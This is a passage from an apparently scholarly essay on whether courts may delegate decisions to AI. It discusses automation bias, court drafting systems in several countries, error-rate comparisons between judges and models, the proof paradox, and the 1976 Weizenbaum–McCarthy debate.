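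EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The credit agency SCHUFA argued that its automated scoring was not a decision, because the bank decided whether to lend. Since the bank's step was not fully automated, the right would have protected almost nobody on this account. The EU Court of Justice held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

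The Wisconsin court accepted one judge's account of a single sentencing decision, whereas the European court looked at what recipients generally do with a score. The European court's approach suits the eviction drafts better. If the county's judges adopt 1,990 of 2,000 drafts, each judge's statement that she considered the matter independently is weak evidence that she did.

The court in *SCHUFA* did not specify what counts as "strongly". Classifying a score as a decision also does not make it unlawful, because EU law permits automated decisions in some circumstances, including where a statute authorises them with suitable safeguards. A high rate of agreement need not mean that judges are deferring to a system, since independent judges would often agree with a good one.

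### The Nevada immunity case

An American court has considered whether a judge can be sued for leaving a ruling entirely to AI. A litigant in Nevada sued the state judge who had ruled in his case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI, without any human thought. Judicial immunity protects judges from damages claims, even for mistaken or malicious rulings, unless the act was not judicial or was done in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. The litigant argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act and a judge who gives away the whole decision has no jurisdiction left.

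Judge Gloria Navarro of the federal court in Nevada dismissed the suit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, in August 2026. According to the order, which law professor Eugene Volokh quotes at Reason, whether an act is judicial depends on factors such as whether it is a normal judicial function and whether the dispute arose from a case before that judge. Issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function, and none of the factors concerns how the judge arrived at the ruling. The litigant had cited no authority for his argument on jurisdiction.

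The court held that the suit would fail even if the allegation were true, without finding that it was. It did not approve the state judge's order either, since immunity covers even corrupt or careless rulings, which an appeal court can still set aside. Volokh notes that the litigant could raise the same objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. The decision therefore removes one remedy but leaves open whether an order made without human judgment is valid. A litigant who appeals on that ground will also have to prove it, perhaps without evidence like the invented authorities that exposed the Quebec arbitrator.

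### How often judges go along

A human sign-off would be a valuable safeguard if judges routinely rejected bad recommendations. The best-studied recommendations are risk scores in American criminal courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research published mainly between 2010 and 2025. It separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and how judges respond to its advice. It concludes that tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges override them at high rates.

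A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, is consistent with this. Researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw a pretrial risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2023) found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2025), found that seeing the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail.

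Similar evidence exists for officials outside the courts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than they followed the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which may have made the civil servants wary. Participants may also have deferred to both kinds of adviser, and a judge who approves whatever a clerk or a computer recommends has delegated the decision in either case.

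Judges can override a tool and still judge the case badly, because their discretion has its usual faults. Ferrari and colleagues cite research on judges who kept that discretion. In work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency for white defendants than for Black ones. An analysis of 27,357 drug sentences in Virginia found that a risk tool's recommendations reduced a disparity between men and women but introduced one that favoured white offenders over Black ones.

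Striking evidence of automation bias among professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly and the least experienced 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 45% and 20%.

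The findings on judges and radiologists are compatible because the two groups used different tools. A judge who receives a risk score has the answer to one question and must still decide the sentence, while the radiologists received a complete answer that they only had to accept. A draft judgment is much closer to what the radiologists received. The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately excludes document generation and automated adjudication, so its findings on overrides don't show how judges treat drafts.

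Risk scores are also fairly weak predictors. The standard measure of their performance, AUC, is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for pretrial tools. Judges may also know relevant things that a score omits, such as an expression of remorse. They have good reason to override such tools and would have less reason to override one that is wrong in 5% of cases.

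The eviction figures show how large the difference could be. Keep the error rates of 10% for the judges and 5% for the system, and assume that every case has two possible outcomes and that the errors are independent. They will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

(0.10 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.14

Suppose a county's judges decide 2,000 cases a year, each with two possible outcomes. Working alone, they would get 200 wrong, while a system that drafts decisions for them gets 100 wrong. If these errors are independent, the judges would disagree with the system in about 280 cases. The number is lower if both tend to err in the same hard cases, but it can't fall below 100, the difference between their error counts. So if the judges refuse only five drafts a year, they accept at least 95 that they would have decided differently alone. Good arguments in the drafts may have changed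 their minds in some of these cases, but if they spend two minutes on each file, habit is a more likely explanation.

The same figures show why judges would get into the habit of signing the system's drafts. The system would be right in 190 of the 280 disagreements, and the judge in only 90. A conscientious judge who knew this, not just a lazy one, might decide to sign every draft, and she would make fewer mistakes if she did. As the system improves, she has more reason to defer to it and sees fewer errors that might keep her alert.

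### Where the human comes in

Several court systems now use tools that produce recommendations or drafts. All of them officially leave the decision to a human, but the human acts at different points and under different pressures.

Ferrari and colleagues describe systems in China that find similar past cases, suggest outcomes and draft judgments. One of them, Xiao Zhi ("Little Wisdom"), has operated in Hangzhou since 2019 and helped to complete one case in under 30 minutes. In some contexts, a judge who disagrees with the AI must explain why in writing. Citing work by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, the group also reports that FaXin, a national model introduced in 2024, alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record counts towards the judge's performance review.

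Requiring judges to explain a departure does not by itself delegate the decision. American federal judges must give reasons when they depart from sentencing guidelines, and they are still considered to decide the cases themselves. The performance review matters more, because disagreeing with FaXin may damage a judge's career, while agreeing takes no extra work and carries no risk. The judge can still legally refuse, but is less free to do so. How often this changes a result is unknown, since it is unclear how many Chinese judgments involve AI at all.

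Brazilian courts use drafting tools in a less coercive setting. In Rio de Janeiro's state court, judges can ask an assistant named ASSIS for a draft decision based on the case file. A judge who has already decided the outcome is using ASSIS as a drafter, but one who asks before reading the file is in the same position as the county's judges. The Supreme Court's tool, MARIA, raises less concern because it drafts summaries and headnotes, which the justices then edit and validate.

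An older Brazilian system, VICTOR, checks whether an appeal raises one of 28 established issues of general importance, a condition for the Supreme Court to hear it. Ferrari and colleagues note that a civil servant makes the final check. This keeps a human in the process but not a judge, which matters to anyone who thinks litigants are owed a judge's decision.

The Los Angeles pilot applies AI to tentative rulings, which California judges post before a hearing so that the parties know what to argue about. Under one procedure that California's court rules allow, a tentative ruling becomes the court's ruling unless a party gives notice by 4 p.m. the day before the hearing that they want to argue. The judge therefore has to decide the case before posting the ruling. If she posts a machine's draft, planning to consider it at the hearing, and neither side asks to argue, no human ever considers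 the case. People without lawyers are most likely to miss the deadline.

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in combining the steps. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) reported on a platform, announced in July, that would cover the whole judicial workflow, in phases over 18 months, under "full human supervision and validation". The first phase began on 28 September. According to the newspaper Aletihad, it gives prosecutors and criminal judges a "judicial assistant" that analyses certain types of case, recommends decisions and drafts judgments with citations. The recommendations are not binding, and the prosecutor or judge makes the final decision.

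These assurances come from the department that runs the platform. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) found no law or regulation in the United Arab Emirates on AI in criminal proceedings as of March 2026. Whether the platform continues only to assist judges will depend on how much time they have to review its output and whether anyone tracks how often they reject it.

Some of Abu Dhabi's other systems already issue orders without human intervention. The Law Reporters' *ADID Expands AI Integration to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services* lists examples, including orders that cancel travel bans and revoke arrest warrants once someone has paid a fine. These are AI determinations in the strict sense, and they affect people's liberty. Still, the system only checks whether a condition has been met, much like the social worker who confirms that a mother is still in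 treatment. It would be performing a core judicial function if it also settled a dispute about whether the fine had been paid.

### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Some legal scholars argue from the evidence on automation bias that a judge who decides together with a machine can be worse than a machine that openly decides alone.

Critics argue that keeping a human in the loop often combines the weaknesses of people and machines, although the usual case for it is that the two have different strengths and can cover each other's weaknesses. People read a machine's output as though a person had written it, so they look for human mistakes and overlook others. They are worst at catching errors in tasks they do badly themselves, such as telling whether a witness is lying, and these are the tasks where help seems most attractive. They also pay less attention as a system proves reliable,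 and lose skills they no longer practice. In the end, the machine's output determines the decision, as it would have under open delegation.

Hidden delegation adds further dangers. A legislature that openly delegated eviction cases to an automated system would presumably require extensive testing and a statute to authorise it. A court that buys an "assistant" may require much less, because it relies on the judge to catch the errors. If the judge can't catch them, a system too unreliable to decide alone ends up deciding cases anyway, and the judge takes the blame for its mistakes.

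The proposed remedy is to divide the work strictly between machines and judges. Machines would take over whole tasks that never needed a judge, such as transcribing hearings or removing names from published judgments, once someone had shown that machines do them well. Judges would do the rest without machine help. For tasks that are hard to separate, like drafting a judgment or answering a question about a particular case, a court or legislature would have to choose openly between a human and a machine, even if that meant banning the machine. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has proposed a milder rule. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that the planned human oversight works.

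One objection is that this argument is too broad. The American judges who overrode their risk tools did not come to defer to them, so shared work does not always become delegation. Human assistants can also shape how a judge sees a case. A judge who reads a law clerk's memorandum before the file starts from the facts the clerk selected, yet few people want to abolish clerks. But a judge chooses her clerks, can question them and knows the usual ways their work fails, while one system's blind spot could affect all 2,000 eviction cases at once.

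A second reply is that the division is less clear than it looks. Even a seemingly clerical task like sorting documents can affect the decision, because a judge may overlook the tenant's text message if the software files it under "miscellaneous". The proposal also offers no middle course for the tasks at the centre of this dispute. Anyone who thinks that only a human may decide whether the tenant complained about the heating would have to forbid the drafts altogether, and judges would lose any help the system might have given them in noticing errors.

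Changing the order of work might keep some of that benefit. The county could require each judge to read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the draft. She would then have her own view, and a disagreement with the draft would prompt her to look again. The county could also include drafts with deliberate errors to measure how many its judges catch, as long as someone withdrew them before they took effect. Both measures are costly, and the first gives up most of the time the drafts were meant to save. If the county will not fund that time, it is relying on its judges not to decide every case themselves.

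## What a low probability of error establishes

If the county rejects the company's system, it accepts about 100 more wrong eviction decisions a year. By the last section's figures, the system would correct 190 of the judges' mistakes and make 90 new ones. Anyone who defends keeping the judges has to explain to the people wronged in those 190 cases why they should lose a home, or rent they are owed, to preserve a procedure.

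A common objection to trades like this is that they sacrifice some people (here, the 90) to help others. The objection is weaker in this case because nobody knows before the hearings who the 90 will be. Each litigant is half as likely to get a wrong decision from the system as from a judge, so each has a selfish reason to choose the system. The results-based case therefore doesn't depend on anyone giving something up for strangers, but it does assume that the risk is about the same for everyone.

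### A right to the better decision

American constitutional law already judges procedures partly by their errors. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. He could object in writing beforehand and have a hearing afterwards, but he argued that due process entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. Its ruling tells courts to weigh three factors, which Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, apply to AI:

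- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the likely value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

On a simple reading, all three favour the eviction system. A tenant's interest in keeping a home is weighty, so avoiding errors matters a great deal, and higher stakes strengthen the case for a system that halves the risk of error. Replacing the system with a human judge would add 100 errors a year, so the judge would be a poor safeguard against error. The system also presumably costs less.

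*Mathews* supports counting error rates, but not counting them alone. The dispute was about when an agency had to hold a hearing, and everyone assumed a person would conduct it. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, warned that bare statistics are rarely a satisfactory measure of a procedure's fairness. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained that same year that the Court's focus on accuracy neglected other concerns of due process, which Ho and colleagues list as dignity, transparency and social trust.

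The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the most systematic case against a right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for such a right: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, defects in how machines reach decisions, and wider effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies a general right, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Such a decision would come from a tool that avoids flawed training data, meets the industry's standards of performance and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

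The county could not simply cite Huq in support of its plan. He thinks machines suit high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare claims and bail predictions. He excludes many matters that courts now resolve by trial, as well as decisions with an ethical component, which would cover whether a flat is "unfit to live in". His reasons were mostly technical, and language models have weakened them, since a model can now apply a phrase like that and give reasons for its answer. But he also wrote that machines cannot take over much of what courts do "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". A low error rate would not show that this is possible, because someone must decide which moral answers are errors before the rate can be measured.

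In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument. He writes that if machines work better on the relevant dimensions, that is at least a provisional case against a right to lower-quality human decisions. He expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He cites eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers as an example of automation that people like. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to use eBay again than those who never had a dispute.

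Coglianese and Huq both use "better" to cover due process and equality as well as accuracy. A defender of human judges could accept a right to the better decision and add that a decision is better, in one respect, if a person makes it.

Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that where AI outperforms people, individuals should have a right to demand it, institutions should have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes forbid humans to intervene. She objects that legislators insist most firmly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, since mistakes do the most harm there. She would compare people and machines on six points: present performance, capacity to serve many people, opacity, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Debates about AI usually list the machine's faults without comparing them with people's, which she calls a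 double standard.

Lobel gives the example of airliners, which may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The example shows that people can accept a rule against human control when their lives are at stake. But everyone on board wants the same thing from an autopilot and would agree that a collision is a failure, whereas the two sides in court want opposing outcomes and often disagree about what a correct result would be.

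Ho and colleagues make a more modest proposal, which is to measure how human and automated systems perform before choosing between them. They compare two American benefit systems that both had due process problems, and the comparison gives no reason to presume in favour of either software or human staff. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse nearly 40,000 people of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Missouri's food-assistance agency relied on human staff, but had too few to give applicants the interviews they needed, and it denied them benefits for missing those interviews.

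Human services can be tested too. Government auditors began checking the US tax authority's telephone advice in the 1970s and found about 87% of the answers correct. In 2023 the authority reported 90.4% accuracy on questions of tax law. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) similarly argues for minimising danger whether it comes from a machine or a person. The county's comparison between 10% and 5% is therefore worth little unless someone audits the judges as carefully as the system.

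Jeremias Adams-Prassl judges the existing European right even more harshly. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) examines its purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He still proposes involving people before, after and above the automated process, for instance by giving them better ways to contest it. His argument counts heavily against a right that is only a means to accuracy, but less against the claim that core judicial functions may not be delegated, which does not rest on accuracy.

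### Models against judges

The older comparisons between judges and machines mostly concerned bail. In 2018, for example, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated how many released defendants would offend or miss court if an algorithm chose whom to release. Researchers could check such predictions against later events. The newer experiments ask language models to decide legal questions, and no later event shows whether the judge or the model was right.

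In the first version of *Judge AI*, released in January 2025, Posner and Saran reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had considered an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The original researchers had varied whether the judges read about a remorseful defendant or one who had mocked the tribunal, and whether the precedent they received favoured upholding or overturning the conviction. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

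GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. With the same precedent and an unsympathetic defendant, every judge upheld it. The model gave the same result to both kinds of defendant almost every time, much like the law students in the original research.

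This result does not clearly show greater accuracy, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, and a judge who declined to follow it broke no rule. Posner and Saran also concede that a defendant's remorse might arguably bear on his intent. A decision that contradicts the reasons given for it is a clearer error. Three of the 31 judges made that error and GPT-4o never did, although the judges had only an hour.

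The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case with a firmer standard of correctness. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. The court had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which did not, as the materials described them. A Wyoming court had to use the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions in total.

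Scores varied widely between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50%, compared with 52% for the judges. The county would therefore have to test its own system, because it could learn little from results for AI in general.

Another 2026 experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, used a different benchmark, treating the judges' average sentence as the best available guide to the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges typically did. But almost any steady decision-maker would do well on this test. If half the judges impose two years and half impose four, a program that always answers "three years" gets a perfect score without reading the file. And if judges as a group are too harsh, the program will be too harsh in every case.

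None of these results directly supports the eviction system's hypothetical 5%. Posner and Saran gave the model agreed facts in one experiment and a court's findings of fact in the other, so it never had to decide whom to believe, which is the central dispute in the eviction case. The judges also worked under tight time limits, without clerks or colleagues. Still, the better models applied the law, as the experiments' designers read it, more reliably than the judges did, and a defender of human judges should not assume that this advantage will disappear in real courts.

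### A thousand errors or three thousand

Suppose a state hears 100,000 contested evictions a year. It has 200 judges, each of whom decides 500 cases and gets 3% of them wrong. A system would get 1% wrong. The expected number of errors is then:

Judges: 0.03 × 100,000 = 3,000

System: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

The difference is 2,000 people a year, and only a serious reason could outweigh it. But each total is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

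If the system's errors were independent of one another, like the results of separate coin tosses, the yearly total would hardly vary. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would be about 31, so nearly every year would bring between 900 and 1,100 errors. But one program makes all 100,000 decisions, and whatever misleads it in one case may mislead it in many others. Let *p* be the probability of error, *n* the number of cases and *ρ* the correlation between errors in any two cases. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The standard deviation is then:

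√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*] )

A correlation of only 0.01 between the system's errors in different cases raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 31 to about 995, nearly as large as the average number of errors. For the judges, the same correlation within each judge's own cases, with none between judges, raises the standard deviation only from 54 to about 132.

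The average of 1,000 could come from 99 years with 500 errors each and one year with 50,500, when an update causes the system to misread a clause that appears in half of all leases. A state that tested the system for ten years would have a 90% chance of missing the bad year. In that case, it would record an error rate of 0.5%, half the true long-run figure.

Similarly, in one of the experiments above, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4.1 gave the designers' answer in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case, though its overall score of 50% looks like guesswork. Using a second system as a check might not help much. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study of criminal sentencing, found that different models gave similar sentences, so they may well share mistakes.

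Correlation does not change the expected number of errors. Someone who thinks every wrongful decision is equally bad, however many others there are, should have no preference between a steady 1,000 a year and the pattern with one disastrous year. In practice, 50,000 wrongful decisions at once would fill the shelters and overwhelm the appeal courts, so each would probably do more harm than an isolated one. Judges' errors can be correlated too, as when a higher court misreads a statute and all 200 judges have to follow that reading.

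Correlated errors also have an advantage, because people can find and correct them together. Langford describes how Australia's government automatically sent half a million flawed debt notices to people on benefits. Advocacy groups responded with a website that automated complaints and helped people organise. If 200 judges had made unrelated mistakes, no single complaint would have fitted so many victims. But while a debt notice can be cancelled, a family evicted in March may have lost its home for good by the time anyone notices the pattern in June.

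The errors may also fall on one group. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 tenants testify through an interpreter, all 1,000 of the system's errors occur in their cases, and the judges get 3% of cases wrong in every group.

| | Judges' errors | System's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases with an interpreter | 150 | 1,000 |
| 95,000 other cases | 2,850 | 0 |
| All cases | 3,000 | 1,000 |

For a tenant with an interpreter, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 3% to 20%. She no longer has a selfish reason to choose the system, so the argument that everyone can expect to benefit from it fails. A defender can still say that the system makes fewer errors overall, but using it now means making some identifiable people worse off for the benefit of others.

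The results-based view has a better answer. If the state knows about the pattern, it can send the 5,000 cases to judges and the rest to the system, for a total of only 150 errors. Unequal accuracy is a reason to assign each case to the judge or the system, depending on which would decide it better, but it doesn't give the other 95,000 tenants a claim to a judge.

The errors can also run mostly in one direction. A court can wrongly evict a tenant or wrongly refuse to return a flat to its owner. Suppose the tenant deserves to win in 1,000 of the 100,000 cases. A program that orders eviction every time, without reading anything, then has an error rate of 1%, the same as the system's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a crime prediction model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

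Now suppose the judges' 3,000 errors consist of 600 wrongful evictions and 2,400 wrongful refusals. Replacing them with the program that always evicts would add 400 wrongful evictions and prevent all 2,400 wrongful refusals. If a wrongful eviction is more than six times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the change makes things worse, although it cuts the total number of errors by two thirds. (A later section discusses whether being wronged by a court adds to the harm of losing a home.)

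No accuracy test can determine whether the right ratio is two or ten. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk scores, where someone has to choose what score counts as "high risk", and that choice trades one kind of mistake against the other. A legislature could set the ratio openly and have the company build the system to match. If it doesn't, the company's engineers will set it by default, perhaps without noticing.

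### When the law allows two answers

These calculations are possible only if someone can tell which decisions are wrong. In the eviction example, a panel of senior judges does this. But the panel might split three to two on whether a flat with one working radiator is unfit to live in. A trial judge who agrees with the minority has not obviously made a mistake, yet her decision counts as an error.

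Counting legally permissible answers as errors can make a system look more accurate than judges when it is not. Suppose the 200 judges made 3,000 supposed errors, but 2,000 of these were in cases where the law permits either answer, while all 1,000 of the system's errors were real. The judges and the system then made the same number of real errors, and the system seemed to make a third as many only because it was better at predicting the majority of the panel.

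*Silicon Formalism* contains a real example of this ambiguity in South Dakota's flexible test. One judge who departed from the law of the state where both parties lived pointed out that the injured woman had been treated in Kansas and that the car had been rented there. Posner and Saran's figures imply that, averaged over the four versions of the case under each state's law, judges gave the designers' answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming law and 45% under South Dakota law. If only the Wyoming cases count, the judges' error rate falls from 48% to roughly 23%, which is still far worse than GPT-5's zero, so the ambiguity explains only part of the gap.

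*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on problems where following a rule conflicts with doing justice in the circumstances. The comparison can show how a model's choices differ from a judge's, but deciding which of them is mistaken requires a view about when rules should give way.

Legal philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules are clear in their central applications but do not settle borderline cases, where judges have to choose. If he was right, some of the 3,000 decisions were never errors. Ronald Dworkin held that there is nearly always a right answer, even when competent lawyers cannot agree on it. On his view, those decisions may have been errors, or the panel's majority may have been wrong, and no further authority could settle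 for certain which was the case.

The company might reply that its system is consistent. Two tenants who each have a single radiator would get the same decision, whereas now the decision depends on which judge hears the case. That is an advantage, and for many litigants it may matter more than accuracy in borderline cases. But this is an argument from equal treatment, so the system has to be compared with other ways of making judges more consistent, such as clearer rules and appeals.

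The benchmarks also depend on people continuing to judge cases. The experiments relied on researchers' reading of the law or on judges' average sentences, and the state relies on its senior panel. If the system decided every eviction for twenty years, the members of a new panel might never have tried an eviction case. The state could keep the error rate meaningful by having judges decide a random sample of cases, but tenants outside the sample would still not have their cases decided by a judge.

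### The spectators who did not pay

A low error rate can be a good reason to adopt a system but a bad reason to rule against a particular person. Philosophers of law call a version of this problem the proof paradox. L. Jonathan Cohen published the standard example in 1977.

A thousand people watch a rodeo. The organiser knows that 499 of them paid and 501 did not. Nobody issued tickets, and there are no witnesses. The organiser picks one spectator at random and sues him for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%. In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so it seems the organiser should win. He could then bring the same case against everyone else and collect from all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid.

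Most people think the organiser should lose, and not only because 50.1% is so close to even. If only ten people had paid, the probability would be 99%, but the evidence still wouldn't depend on what this man did at the gate. Some courts have taken the same view. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off a street in Massachusetts at night, and she sued the only company licensed to run buses there. The court held that this was not enough to show the bus was the company's, since it might have been someone else's.

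One explanation is that good evidence is *sensitive*: it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. Huq illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, infers that it is probably blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been red, the friend would have believed something else, but the owner would still have inferred that it was probably blue. Similarly, the figure of 501 would be the same if this spectator had paid and somebody else had not.

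David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher have argued that sensitivity matters in law because of incentives. If courts held spectators liable on statistical evidence alone, a man who paid would face the same risk of liability as a man who didn't, so he would have less reason to pay. Huq accepts the point but notes that deterrence is the state's interest. Deterrence does not explain why the spectator himself has a complaint, especially if statistical evidence would make verdicts more accurate overall.

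The eviction system's 99% accuracy describes the decision-maker, while the rodeo figure is the evidence against the spectator. A ruling against the tenant therefore need not rest on the fact that the system is usually right. The 200 judges are right 97% of the time, and nobody thinks their verdicts rest on statistics for that reason. A judge who rules against the tenant bases her verdict on the text messages and the testimony, not on her success rate, which is a reason to trust her with the case.

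The same can be true of a machine. If the tenant reported the broken heating, the file probably contains a message about it, and a system that reads the file will probably respond to that message. Its output is then sensitive to what she did. Huq similarly answers the general complaint that machines ignore the individual by arguing that a designer can give a machine individual evidence and that a human can rely on statistics. Judges use generalisations all the time, for instance that people with no heating in November usually complain in writing.

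The paradox does apply to the program that evicts everyone. The program has the same 1% error rate as the system that reads each file, but its decision would be the same whatever the tenant had done. It treats her as the organiser treats the spectator. A real system could fall between the two. It might have learned that tenants who owe four months' rent nearly always lose, and give the arrears so much weight that a message about the heating hardly matters. Its error rate could stay very low, because few such tenants have a good defence.

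Testers can check for this more easily in a machine than in a judge, because a judge cannot forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. They can take a real file, remove the message about the heating and run the system again, then put the message back, change only the amount of rent owed and run it once more. If the result changes with the arrears but not with the message, the system is relying on what tenants like her usually do.

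A system that passes this test avoids the proof paradox even if it gives no reasons. It would be like a breath-test machine, whose readings courts accept because they depend on the driver's own breath and have a measured error rate. But if a tenant asked why she had to leave, a judge could explain why they did not believe a particular message, whereas the system's answer would be that it had processed her file and is right 99% of the time.

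## Arguments that a correct result is not enough

The idea that a computer should not decide a case, even if it might decide correctly, predates any computer capable of trying. In April 1976, the computer scientists Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford argued about it in messages sent between their laboratories' computers. Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* objected to using computers as judges and psychotherapists, and McCarthy had drafted a hostile review of it.

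### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and Moor

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's. He also worried about what certain uses of computers do to people. A surgeon has to treat a patient as an object while cutting, he wrote, but nobody should ever push the patient into seeing himself as one. He feared that therapy by computer would do this even if the symptoms went away. He noted that a lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what patients lose in the process.

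McCarthy answered two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear often come to understand the world much as others do, so unusual experience need not produce an alien mind. He also preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality.

McCarthy's objection is a good short version of the results-based reply. If a treatment does further damage, that damage belongs in the measure of how well the treatment works. Likewise, if a machine's judgment humiliates tenants, the county should weigh that harm against the benefit of 100 fewer wrong decisions a year. Weizenbaum had also called some research obscene, and McCarthy wanted a definition, asking how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

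Weizenbaum's closest thing to a criterion was that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises him. But a clerk who checks the fee on a court filing also treats people this way, and Weizenbaum accepted that everyone has to be clinical towards others in many situations.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gives a more systematic answer in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He quotes Weizenbaum's view that computers might reach correct judicial decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". "Bases" could mean a computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers. Moor thinks the workings matter little in principle, since people trust each other's decisions without looking inside each other's heads. How much the justifications matter depends on the task. A gambler who keeps picking winning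 horses does not need to explain how, but a professor who grades essays does, because nobody can compile a clear record of right and wrong grades.

Judging is more like grading, but Moor saw no reason why a computer could not one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could already explain its drug recommendations, and experts in an early test found 75% of them acceptable. Moor considered a computer's competence at a given task an empirical matter, and for most tasks nobody yet knew how competent computers would become.

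Moor did not think that competence settles who should decide. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power. He would allocate power between people and computers by asking which choice better serves human goals in each situation. He rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, he thought it would be better to prevent people from taking over. His one exception was that computers should never choose our basic goals and values or the priorities among them, because we would have no further goals by which to judge the choice.

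The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone can keep to this exception. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argues that values are too intertwined with computer decision-making for people to keep decisions about values for themselves. In the eviction system, for example, priorities determine how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful eviction, and how cold a flat must be before it is unfit to live in. A legislature could fix the ratio, but it could not list every combination of cold, damp and unpaid rent, so the system would settle some priorities case by case.

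Moor could reply that he meant only ultimate values, such as happiness and truth. His exception would then survive Johnson's criticism, but it would still allow a computer to decide every eviction case. If the exception also covers smaller priorities, it bars computers from a large part of judging, and Moor would need a reason for that which doesn't depend on results.

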